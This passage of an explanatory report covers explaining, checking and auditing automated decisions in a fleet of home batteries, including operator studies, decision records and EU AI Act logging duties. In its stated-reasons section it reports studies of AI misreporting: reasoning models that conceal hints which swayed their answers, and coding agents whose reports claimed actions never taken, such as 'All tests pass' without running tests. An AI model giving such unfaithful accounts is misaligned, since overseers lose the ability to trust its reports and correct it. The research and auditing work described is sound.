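But simple models sometimes perform much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a dataset on which a decision tree scored 0.448 and XGBoost, an opaque model, scored 0.638, although a newer interpretable neural network reached 0.634. Interpretable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially compact models took significantly longer.

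There are still good reasons to explain some models afterwards. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) mentions models of raw sensory data, and older or inaccessible systems that nobody can redesign. A battery company may buy diagnostic software from the manufacturer that it can run but not inspect. Rudin suggests that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The battery company could ask its suppliers for the same comparison. For diagnoses based on temperature, voltage and age, the company should probably try an interpretable model first.

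### Optimisers and learned policies

An optimiser is easier to explain in one respect, because engineers have already written down its goal and constraints. A constraint is binding if it prevents a better result. Its shadow price is how much the result would improve if someone relaxed the constraint by one unit.

Suppose a battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh), must keep 2 kWh in reserve and can deliver up to 5 kW between 6 and 8 pm. Electricity sells for 40 cents per kWh, and replacing it overnight costs 10 cents. The optimiser sells 8 kWh. The power limit would have allowed 10 kWh, so it is not binding and its shadow price is zero. The reserve is binding, with a shadow price of 30 cents per kWh. A faithful explanation is that the battery stopped at 8 kWh because of the reserve, and that each additional kWh sold would have earned a net 30 cents.

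The same figure helps the person who sets the reserve. Across 100,000 such batteries, the reserve costs $60,000 in lost profit per evening, which the company can weigh against the value of backup power. A shadow price holds only within a certain range, which here is 2 kWh because after that the battery is empty.

Yes-or-no choices, such as which technician visits which house, don't have shadow prices in the ordinary sense. The engineer can instead remove a constraint, run the optimiser again and compare the two plans. Some choices have no reason behind them. For example, if either of two identical batteries could supply the last 5 kW, the faithful explanation is that the optimiser chose between them arbitrarily.

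Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions, which usually contains no list of constraints for an engineer to consult. Some of these systems estimate the long-term reward of each available action, and the estimates can serve as an explanation. Suppose a controller leaves a battery idle at 5 pm because it estimates that selling now would earn 90 cents and waiting until 7 pm would earn $1.20. If it also tracks the parts of each estimate, it can display $1.20 in sales minus 30 cents of battery wear for selling now, and $1.50 minus 30 cents for waiting. The whole difference comes from the expected evening price, so the operator knows to check the price forecast.

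Other learned policies output an action without estimating the alternatives. Engineers can try the alternatives in a simulator, but the results show what the simulator predicts, not how the policy calculated its action. In both cases, the estimates are least reliable for actions the system rarely tried in training.

### Stated reasons and tool records

A language-model agent can give its reasons in ordinary sentences. Suppose it reads a customer's complaint and a battery's fault history, then orders a repair "because the temperature has been rising for two weeks". The temperature may be the reason, but the angry tone of the complaint may also have influenced the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. Asking for an explanation may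 also change the decision.

Researchers often test a model's stated reasons by planting a hint, such as a remark that favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, so a faithful account should mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Such results also depend on the counting method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

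What an operator can learn about a decision also depends on whether they see the model's reasoning or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its intermediate reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of the cases.

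Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to more natural prompts. Their software changes the prompt, runs the model again and counts how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, a model gave the wrong range for a random number function in 26 of 30 runs. When the software renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. The researchers also found unfaithful reasoning in reasoning models that no planted hint had caused.

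Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, and none of them made another AI system better at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something, so they may be better at finding hidden information than at explaining ordinary decisions.

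For now, rerunning the agent with changed inputs seems the most dependable way to check its reasons. A full investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1 to $2, while a technician visit costs $200. The battery company could remove the angry sentences from the complaint, run the agent 30 times and see whether it still orders the repair.

Another check is the record of the tools an agent used, which is created by the software around the agent and not by the agent itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such records with the agents' own reports in 5,851 coding sessions. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. More seriously, some claims had no basis in the record. One agent reported "All tests pass" although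 it had not run any. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not reliably measure how common unsupported claims were, because the language model they used as a checker often disagreed with human judgement. Their results also come only from coding. Still, if a battery company's agent reports that it checked a second temperature sensor, ordinary software can easily look for that query in the record. But finding the query does not prove that the reading affected the decision. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be justifications after the fact.

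### Causes outside the model

A faithful explanation of the model's decision can still give the wrong reason for what happened to the device. Suppose a gateway starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit after an update, so that a battery at 35°C appears to be at 95°C. The model flags the battery, and the explanation correctly attributes the decision to a temperature reading of 95. The cause is a missing unit conversion, which the explanation can't reveal.

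*IoXT* (Georgiades, 2026), a conceptual paper on explaining connected devices, lists other ways the network can alter what a model receives, including lost packets, buffering, and duplicated or out-of-order messages. A lost packet can be especially hard to notice. If the gateway repeats the last reading when a new one fails to arrive, the model may receive a steady 24°C for an hour while the battery overheats. The explanation "No alarm, because the temperature was stable" would then accurately describe why the model raised no alarm, but it would be badly wrong about the battery's temperature. An explanation for an operator should therefore include the source and age of each important reading.

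The cause of a decision may also lie in another device. If a household's battery is used more heavily because the controller is making up for other batteries that dropped out, the household's own battery data will not show why. And if a local rule overrode the central plan, even a perfect explanation of the plan will not explain what the battery did.

Georgiades proposes measuring what share of the necessary layers an explanation covers. If the layers are sensing, communication, preprocessing, the model, the decision and the actuator, an explanation of the model alone covers one sixth of them. The measure shows when an explanation is incomplete, but it weights every layer equally, so an explanation that covers five of the six may still leave out the layer that failed.

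Georgiades also cautions that tracing a sensor's reading to an action does not prove that the reading caused the action. To find out, an engineer can correct the reading and run the decision again. If the controller keeps the battery connected at 35°C, the wrong unit caused the disconnection. This test works only if the organisation has stored the original inputs and the software version.

### Explaining after an urgent action

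Explanations take time and computing power, which small devices often lack. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that an exact Shapley calculation considers every combination of features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so tools such as SHAP usually estimate the values from a sample. Even so, Létoffé and colleagues measured average running times of up to 28 seconds on data in tables and 281 seconds on small images. At 28 seconds per explanation, one computer would need eight and a half hours to explain the 1,094 daily alarms in the earlier example, and more than a month to explain one prediction for each of the 100,000 batteries.

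When a battery is overheating, even 28 seconds is too long to wait for an explanation before acting. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation* (Tolay, 2026) describes a gateway that defends a network of devices by separating fast actions from slower reasoning. The fast part might slow or block a suspicious device's traffic for a limited time, in a way that can be reversed. The slower part gives the administrator an explanation, for example that a thermostat contacted unexpected outside services, which is more useful than a numerical feature weight. Tolay has not built or measured the system, so it is unclear how much delay this would save.

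The battery company could use a similar arrangement. A local rule disconnects the battery and immediately sends a short reason, such as "cell above 60°C for ten seconds". This explanation takes almost no computation and is faithful because it is the rule itself. The cloud software can then take a minute to compare sensors and calculate counterfactuals before an operator decides whether to reconnect the battery. Tolay's time limit would be a bad idea here because a battery that might catch fire should not reconnect automatically before someone has checked it.

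A later explanation has to use the readings and software version from the time of the action. If engineers retrain the diagnostic model overnight, running the new version in the morning may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the disconnection. A language model that writes up the incident can also give a wrong reason, and make it sound more convincing. The reasons should come from rerunning the software that made the decision, and the language model can then put them into readable sentences for the household.

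## Whether explanations help operators decide

A faithful explanation may not change what an operator does. It helps operators decide only if it leads them to accept more of the controller's correct recommendations and reject more of its wrong ones. Both rates matter because an explanation that simply makes operators more likely to agree will raise the first and lower the second.

Explanations can raise operators' overall accuracy while also leading them to accept more mistaken proposals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed battery disconnections are mistaken. Without explanations, operators accept 80% of the correct proposals and reject half of the mistaken ones, so they decide 770 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 90% of the correct proposals but reject only 40% of the mistaken ones, so they decide 850 cases correctly. Accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but operators also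 disconnect working batteries in ten more households.

Many studies measure trust, satisfaction, workload or speed rather than whether operators make better decisions. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), an experiment on process control rooms, reports that AI support lowered perceived workload and improved participants' awareness of the situation. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants who supervised a ship's collision avoidance system liked seeing its proposed manoeuvre beside the alternatives, although this gave them more to process. Such results are useful to designers, but an operator who is quick, relaxed and satisfied can still approve a mistake.

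Experiments on energy and process operators rarely isolate the effect of an explanation. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One of the four groups had AI decision support, but the study tested that support as a whole. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in electricity grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". The closest evidence comes from studies of factory inspectors and security analysts, and general experiments have to fill the gaps.

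### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best result in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers to check 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Some also saw a heatmap showing where the AI suspected a defect. Workers with heatmaps followed 98.6% of the AI's correct predictions (93.5% for the others) and overruled 96.9% of its wrong ones (86.4% for the others). Both groups took about five seconds per image.

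The same researchers tested heatmaps on 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. As in the factory experiment, participants followed more of the correct predictions when they saw heatmaps (82.1% instead of 72.4%), but the radiologists also overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). Their overall accuracy improved, so the researchers count both experiments as successes, but only in the factory experiment did heatmaps help people both follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

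The AI's published accuracy implies that it made only five wrong predictions in each set of images, so the results on wrong advice depend heavily on which images those were. The difference between the experiments is still plausible, because a worker can compare the marked spot with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing, while a faint shadow on a lung may remain ambiguous even after the heatmap highlights it.

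### Accepting more of everything

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's own software for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. He gave 167 professional security analysts 25 emails each. Of these analysts, 56 saw the software's verdict and a brief reason for it, and 52 worked without AI. Bono planted errors by reversing some verdicts and supplying plausible reasons for them. When the software wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those without AI. The first group missed these threats even though Microsoft had told them that about 5% of the software's clearances were wrong.

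The table compares this trial with the two heatmap experiments. Its last column gives d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish wrong actions from correct ones. It is calculated here from each group's average rates.

| Participants | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, without and with heatmaps | 93.5%, 98.6% | 86.4%, 96.9% | 2.6, 4.1 |
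| Radiologists, without and with heatmaps | 72.4%, 82.1% | 57.7%, 50.8% | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Security analysts judging cleared emails, without AI and with verdict and reason | 65%, 86% | 83%, 54% | 1.3, 1.2 |

The factory workers became much better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, but the security analysts did not. The analysts mainly became more willing to accept that an email was harmless. They were more careful with emails that the software flagged as malicious, and were not significantly more likely than analysts without AI to confirm a false alarm. A battery company should therefore be at least as concerned about explanations of why a battery is safe as about explanations of why it is dangerous.

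Bono's trial had no group that saw only the verdict, so it can't separate the effect of the reason from that of the verdict. Bansal, Wu and colleagues compared AI advice with and without explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They had 1,626 online workers judge the tone of beer and book reviews or answer law school admission questions. People did no better with explanations than with the AI's confidence score alone. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

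Bansal and colleagues also identified a weakness in earlier studies that had favoured explanations. In those studies, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy. Evaluating a fleet controller's explanations by overall accuracy has the same problem if the controller is right 99% of the time.

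Explanations sometimes have no measurable effect on whether people accept a suggestion. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, 12 of them experienced shift planners, reviewed six suggested changes to a staff rota. They accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and it didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong. Eye tracking showed that the share of time participants spent looking at the rota fell from 73% to 65% when explanations were shown. An operator who is given an explanation may likewise spend less time looking at device readings that could contradict it.

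### Right advice with a wrong reason

A wrong explanation can also make people reject good advice. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) describes experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. In the second experiment, 30 participants had five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a broken one. They always saw a simulated AI's verdict, and in half of the experiment a red box also marked the supposed fault. Boxes in the right place cut the error rate from 32.7% to 1.9%.

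When the AI correctly reported a fault but the box marked an intact bar, the error rate rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the tray, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and they looked at the real fault less often. Many apparently checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong and concluded the whole tray was fine.

If the battery controller correctly identified a failing battery but its explanation listed the wrong sensor, the operator could find that sensor normal and reject the disconnection. When the stated reason proves wrong, the operator should therefore diagnose the battery again before deciding that it is healthy.

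### Comparing kinds of explanation

Two studies suggest that counterfactuals help more than some other formats. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 179 people judged four loan applications before and after seeing an explanation. Counterfactuals raised the average number of correct decisions by 0.31, while lists of important features and if-then rules made no significant difference. Participants were least satisfied with the counterfactuals, so a company that chooses a format by asking operators which they like might not choose the most helpful one.

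However, the published averages don't fit the design. Each participant saw two right and two wrong predictions. Agreeing with a right prediction adds one to both the agreement score and the number of correct decisions, but a wrong prediction can add to only one of them. A participant's two scores can therefore total at most six, yet the averages for the group that improved most total 6.32. The result is weak evidence unless this discrepancy can be explained.

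Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared formats for explaining security alerts. Participants' accuracy was 65% with a confidence bar, 71% with a written reason, 78% with a counterfactual and 82% with a confidence bar that they could expand to see the reasoning. Only 12 of the 24 participants were working analysts, each person judged four alerts per format, and Rajhans works for a company that sells security software. The study gives some support for a short display with optional detail, but it had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the formats is better than none.

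### When an explanation is worth reading

These results make more sense when we consider how long an explanation takes to check. If diagnosing a battery from scratch takes 10 minutes and comparing two temperature sensors takes 20 seconds, an operator can realistically check an explanation that names the sensor. If checking the explanation takes as long as repeating the diagnosis, a busy operator will probably accept or ignore it without checking.

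Explanations also help when they refer to something the operator can inspect. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched software direct simulated traffic on a display that marked the aircraft the software treated as relevant. They noticed that it was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots. The controllers could tell that the software was too cautious without knowing how it made its calculations. The study collected their comments and did not measure decisions, but the comments show that they were checking the software's reasoning against their own knowledge of traffic.

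An explanation adds little if it repeats what the operator already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people detect deceptive text, but they gave little new information to people judging whether a text was positive or negative, whose accuracy barely changed. An operator can already see a battery's high temperature on the screen, but may not know that the model's training data included no batteries with that battery's firmware. Rajhans recommends showing operators such blind spots, where their own judgement matters most.

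CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to request explanations so that they can validate an AI system's output. But they say that explanation tools are designed to help AI developers, and call it "an open question" whether these tools would be adequate for operational technology. Their caution is justified because the strongest positive result involved faults that workers could see for themselves within seconds, while an operator far from the battery needs a well-designed screen to get a comparable view.

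### One screen for 40 batteries

Suppose that at 6:40 pm the controller proposes disconnecting 40 batteries because its model gives each at least a 30% chance of failing within a week. None has reached 60°C, the temperature at which a local rule would disconnect it without the operator's approval. The operator has one minute to make a first decision. The table compares three ways to explain the proposal.

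| Format | Example on the screen | What the operator can check in one minute | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Temperature +20 points, charge cycles +6, voltage +3 | Whether the temperature reading is high | Whether the reading is correct, and what else the operator could do |
| Counterfactual | "If the cells were 3 degrees cooler, the controller would not disconnect them" | How close the case is to the limit, and whether a sensor could be wrong by that much | Whether the sensor is wrong |
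| Short account | The cause, the uncertainty, an alternative and how to undo the action | Whether a second sensor agrees, and whether a milder action would do | Anything the software did not look up |

The short account might read: "Main sensors show 49 to 53°C. In 39 batteries, the second sensor shows 32 to 34°C. Their gateways received new software last night, and the model has not been tested with it. The alternative is to stop charging and discharging for one hour but keep backup power available. Operators can reconnect a battery remotely in about one minute if it is online. Two homes are on backup power now and would lose power."

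With this account, the operator can compare the two temperature readings for a few batteries to confirm that they disagree. Pausing the 39 batteries is a sensible first step because it removes the heat from charging if the main sensors are right and has little effect on households if they are wrong. An engineer can then check the gateway software. The counterfactual is still useful as an optional detail because the engineer can use it to see how large a sensor error would have changed the proposal.

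The account describes uncertainty as a disagreement between two sensors because people often misread more abstract displays. Rollwagen and colleagues drew shaded bands around forecasts of staff absences, with wider bands for greater uncertainty. On average, only a quarter of the days participants named as most uncertain were correct. The bands also reduced people's confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

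The screen should also give evidence against disconnection. *ContextBuddy* (2025) uses an approach called evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting evidence for a second answer made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, although explaining only the AI's own answer led to better performance overall. When an operator has one minute to decide, showing one alternative and its main advantage is probably enough.

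### Explaining 40 cases as a group

Reviewing the 40 proposals at one minute each would take 40 minutes, so the screen has to explain most of them together. But both sensors on the fortieth battery show 51°C, and its gateway did not receive the new software, so it probably is overheating. An operator who attributes all 40 proposals to a bad update will leave that battery connected.

Several obvious ways of summarising the group would hide this battery. The model read only the main sensors, so all 40 batteries have similar feature lists, and software that grouped them by explanation would put them together. The average reading from the second sensors would be about 33.5°C, which looks reassuring. An operator who opened three of the 40 cases at random would have only a 7.5% chance of seeing this one.

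The grouping software should therefore compare facts that the model did not use, such as the second sensor's reading, the gateway's software version, recent calls from the household and whether a technician is on site. If a battery differs from the rest, the software should list it separately above the group, and the group's buttons should not affect it. The operator could then disconnect the fortieth battery and pause the other 39 with separate commands. For the group, the screen should show counts and ranges ("39 of 39 second sensors show 32 to 34°C") instead of averages. The software can still miss differences in facts it does not compare, so the operator also needs a way to remove a battery from the group.

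The company can test whether the screen works by planting wrong recommendations and randomly showing operators each recommendation with or without its short explanation. If the explanation raised the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject from 50% to 70%, the company would need about 90 wrong recommendations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The 39 batteries with the same gateway fault should count as one wrong recommendation, because an operator who recognizes the fault can judge all of them.

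## Records that let an auditor reconstruct a decision

Suppose the operator approved all 40 disconnections at 6:40 pm, including the 39 that resulted from faulty gateway software. One of those households had no backup power during a blackout and complained to the regulator four months later. The operator only had to decide whether to accept the proposal, but the auditor who investigates the complaint needs to know what happened, which rules applied at the time and whether the decision was typical.

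The auditor therefore needs a decision record containing the stored inputs, software version, output, command and result of one automated decision. An explanation written after the complaint cannot replace this record, because only evidence stored at the time of the decision can confirm the explanation. Georgiades warns that if a system never recorded which sensor produced a value or which model version used it, nobody can recreate those links with certainty after an accident.

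The record also has to include the rules that applied when the controller made the decision. Suppose the company raised the risk threshold for disconnecting a device from 30% to 50% in August. A June disconnection at 34% would look like a violation to an auditor who had only the new threshold, although the controller followed the one in force at the time.

### What the record should contain

The table shows a record for the household's battery, with invented values.

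| Field | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Battery 48213, decision 7fa3 | To find the matching entries from the sensor, controller and inverter |
| Synchronised time | Reading 18:39:58, decision 18:40:00, clocks accurate to 0.1 seconds | To put events in order |
| Sensor values and quality | Main sensor 51°C, second sensor 33°C, both readings 2 seconds old | To see whether the inputs were recent and agreed with each other |
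| Versions | Diagnostic model 4.2, gateway software 2.8 | To rerun the decision and find other homes with the same fault |
| Active limits | Propose disconnection at 30% risk, local cut-off at 60°C | To judge the decision by the rules of that day |
| Output | 34% risk of failure within a week | To check that the controller applied its own rule |
| Who decided | Controller proposed, operator 17 approved at 18:40:41 | To check that someone with the right authority approved it |
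| Command sent | Disconnect, 18:40:42 | To separate a bad decision from a bad transmission |
| Command executed | Battery disconnected, 18:40:44 | To rule out a lost command or a local override |
| Result | 19 hours without backup power, technician found healthy cells | To learn whether the decision was right |

The result of a decision is the last thing to be recorded, sometimes weeks after the rest. The company should add it as a new entry with the same decision number and leave the original entry unchanged.

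Each recorded time needs a stated accuracy because devices' clocks disagree. If the gateway's clock runs four seconds fast, it will record the 18:39:58 reading as taken at 18:40:02, and the controller will appear to have decided before the reading existed. Georgiades proposes storing each clock's uncertainty and reporting a violation only when a cause appears later than its effect by more than the tolerance. With a stated uncertainty of five seconds, the auditor would know that the record can't show whether the reading or the decision came first.

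A draft European logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event. This matters because a company that records only alarms and commands will have no evidence about a battery that overheated while the gateway kept repeating an old temperature.

A log entry such as "operator 17 approved" doesn't show whether the operator reviewed anything. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and versions is not enough when people and AI share a decision, since many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. It proposes also recording when authority is transferred, when someone exercises oversight and who is responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates this with an invented hiring process and a public case involving Air Canada, so it provides no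 evidence from control rooms.

Still, the idea suits a fleet, where the company could store what the screen showed, when the operator opened the request and whether the approval came from a click or a time-out. In the Austin school bus incident, a stored copy of the picture the remote agent saw, with its arrival time, would show whether the picture was out of date. The privacy association IAPP says evidence of oversight includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervention and the escalation route.

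No list of fields will be complete at the start. The draft international logging standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The battery company might not have thought to record the gateway's software version until an update went wrong. The company should revise the list after each incident.

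### How chained hashes reveal tampering

An organisation under investigation may want to change its records. Chained hashes can reveal such changes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash, however long the data are. Changing one character gives an entirely different hash, and the method's designers intended that constructing other data with the same hash would be infeasible.

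In a chain, the software calculates each hash from the current record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes the main sensor's reading in record 500 from 51°C to 61°C, hash 500 no longer matches the record. Correcting hash 500 makes hash 501 wrong, and so on to the end of the chain. Deleting or inserting a record in the middle has the same effect.

However, someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate every later hash, which takes an ordinary computer minutes for a day's records. The company therefore has to deposit the latest hash with someone it doesn't control, such as the regulator or an insurer. If it does this every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour's records. Each battery can have its own chain, and the company can combine the 100,000 latest hashes, one from each chain, into a single hash and deposit only that.

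The chain shows that nobody has changed the records since the deposit, but it can't show that they were accurate when written. If the gateway reported the wrong temperature, the chain preserves the wrong temperature. It also can't reveal that a record was never written. Regular schedules help, because if a battery should produce 288 records a day and produced 287, an auditor can see that one is missing.

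### When a replay fails

An auditor can test a decision by running the recorded version of the software on the stored inputs. A fixed rule should give the same answer every time. If the replay gives a different answer, either the record is incomplete or the company ran different software from the version it recorded.

Randomness is one reason an honest replay may fail. CISA and ASD's ACSC explain that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Some optimisers and learning systems also make random choices. If the company runs the software itself, it can often store the random seed, the number from which the software generates those choices. Even with the seed, small rounding differences between computers can matter near a limit, for example by turning a risk of 30.01% into 29.99%.

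After an update, a version number won't let an auditor reconstruct an earlier decision unless the company kept that version, its settings and the other software it needs. A model that keeps learning during operation may change several times a day, so the company has to save copies of it regularly or record every change.

If a vendor hosts the model, the company may be unable to save a copy. The vendor may replace the model without changing its name, or retire it before the audit. The company can store the full request and response, ask for an exact version identifier and require the vendor by contract to keep old versions available. If the old version is unavailable, the stored response still shows what the model answered, but nobody can test what it would have answered with a different temperature.

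An auditor can still learn something about a random system by rerunning it. If a language-model agent orders a repair in all 30 reruns, the original order was probably not due to chance. If it orders one in only 12, the household got a technician partly by chance, which may be a more serious finding than a single wrong order.

A company should test whether replay works before a complaint arrives, for example by rerunning 100 random decisions each month and investigating any that come out differently. This would probably reveal missing fields while engineers can still add them.

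### A flight recorder spread across devices

Decision records from a fleet may be scattered across sensors, gateways, cloud servers and other companies' systems. Georgiades proposes a distributed version of an aircraft's flight recorder to bring them together. In normal operation, each component keeps a small amount of evidence. A sensor might store recent sequence numbers and calibration details, a gateway the conversions it applied, and the cloud software the model's version and output. When something goes wrong, the components preserve their evidence from the relevant period and protect it against changes.

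Shared identifiers and links between records let an investigator trace a disconnection back to the operator's approval, the model's output and the two temperature sensors. The investigator can also trace forward from the faulty gateway software to every decision it may have affected. In the running example, the forward search would find the 39 disconnections. It might also find batteries that the controller charged too slowly because they seemed hot, even if their owners never noticed a problem.

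Georgiades calls a safety- or policy-relevant action an orphan if nobody can trace it to the decision that authorised it and the evidence behind that decision. He measures completeness as

trace completeness = verified links ÷ required links

If the record of a disconnection requires eight links and the auditor can verify seven, the record is 87.5% complete. The record of a critical action should be 100% complete or explicitly marked as incomplete. If 12 of 400 critical disconnections have incomplete records, the orphan rate is 3%.

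Georgiades has not built or tested this design. His paper gives requirements, formulas and an example record, but no measurements of how much bandwidth, memory or energy the recorder would use. It also describes a certification label that does not yet exist. Some of the design's components already exist, including a general standard for describing where data came from and tools that follow a request through several computers. Whether cheap devices from competing manufacturers can keep their records linked through years of updates and failures remains untested.

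The recorder also needs a trigger. A fire or a sudden loss of power is an obvious one, but a mistaken diagnosis may look normal until the household complains. If the gateway stores only the last 24 hours, its evidence will be gone by then. A fire can also destroy the battery's memory. The company should therefore send a basic record of every decision to central storage and use the distributed recorder for extra detail.

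### How much to store

Saving a 1-kilobyte record for each battery every five minutes produces 28.8 million records a day, or about 29 gigabytes (GB). Six months of records take up about 5.3 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per GB per month, storing them costs about $105 a month, which is less than the cost of one technician visit.

The fields in the table fit in a kilobyte because each record only names the model version, which the company stores once, instead of containing a copy of the model.

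Raw sensor data need much more space. If each battery sends a 200-byte reading every two seconds, the fleet produces 864 GB a day and 158 TB in six months. The company could keep these readings only for the ten minutes before and after each alarm. With the 1,094 daily alarms in the earlier example, that comes to about 0.13 GB a day. But any such rule discards detail about problems that raised no alarm.

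According to the international draft from CEN, logging can also slow a system down. The draft requires the documentation to specify how the system handles logging failures, such as a full log memory. As with unanswered approval requests, when logging fails the company should still disconnect a battery that may be about to catch fire, but hold routine updates until logging works again.

### Which decisions to check

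An auditor can't read 28.8 million records a day, but software can check all of them for simple breaches, such as a set point above the active limit or a disconnection without a required approval. Questions such as whether a diagnosis was reasonable require human judgement.

For those, the auditor can take a random sample. By the same 3/n rule of thumb as for software updates, an auditor who finds no errors among 300 independent decisions can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This assumes that the auditor would recognise every error in the sample. If the auditor would recognise only half, finding none rules out only rates above about 2%.

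Even a 1% error rate would mean 288,000 wrong decisions a day. That may be tolerable when each wrong set point wastes a few cents, but the sample would probably miss rare, dangerous decisions. If one decision in a million were dangerous, the fleet would make about 29 a day, and a random sample of 300 would have only a 0.03% chance of including one.

The sample would also consist almost entirely of set points. If the controller makes 100 disconnections a day, the auditor would have to draw about a thousand samples of 300 to expect to see one. Disconnections, repairs and software updates therefore each need their own sample, and the auditor should also target the riskiest cases. These could include disconnections where two sensors disagreed, actions an operator overruled, decisions soon after an update and cases that led to complaints.

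An auditor can use targeted samples to find errors but not to estimate how common errors are. If 20 of 100 disputed disconnections were mistaken, the rate among all disconnections could be far below 20%, since households with correctly disconnected batteries have less reason to complain. The auditor should report results from targeted samples separately.

The auditor should choose the sample after the company has deposited its hashes, so that the company can't alter the chosen records undetected. For at least some cases, the auditor also needs evidence from outside the log, such as a technician's report, because a disconnection based on a wrong temperature reading can look correct in the company's own records.

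### Logging under the EU AI Act

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act set logging duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Spanish AI supervisor reproduces these articles in its record-keeping guide (AESIA, 2025). Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation.

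Article 19 applies to providers, which develop a system or have it developed, and place it on the market or put it into service under their own name. Article 26(6) applies to deployers, which use a system under their own authority. Both must keep the automatically generated logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

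The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so a log could omit several rows of the table above without clearly breaking Article 12. The words "under their control" also matter in a fleet, because if a vendor hosts the controller and a manufacturer runs the gateways, the battery company may hold only part of the evidence. Its contracts should specify who keeps which logs and how an auditor can get them.

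Six months may also be too short. If the controller wears out batteries by charging them badly, households may not notice the lost capacity for years. CEN's European draft requires providers to keep logs until irreversible harm can be identified and attributed. The battery company could keep a 1-kilobyte daily summary for each battery long after deleting the detailed records. These summaries would take up about 37 GB a year for the whole fleet.

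Technical standards should eventually make these duties more specific. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management.

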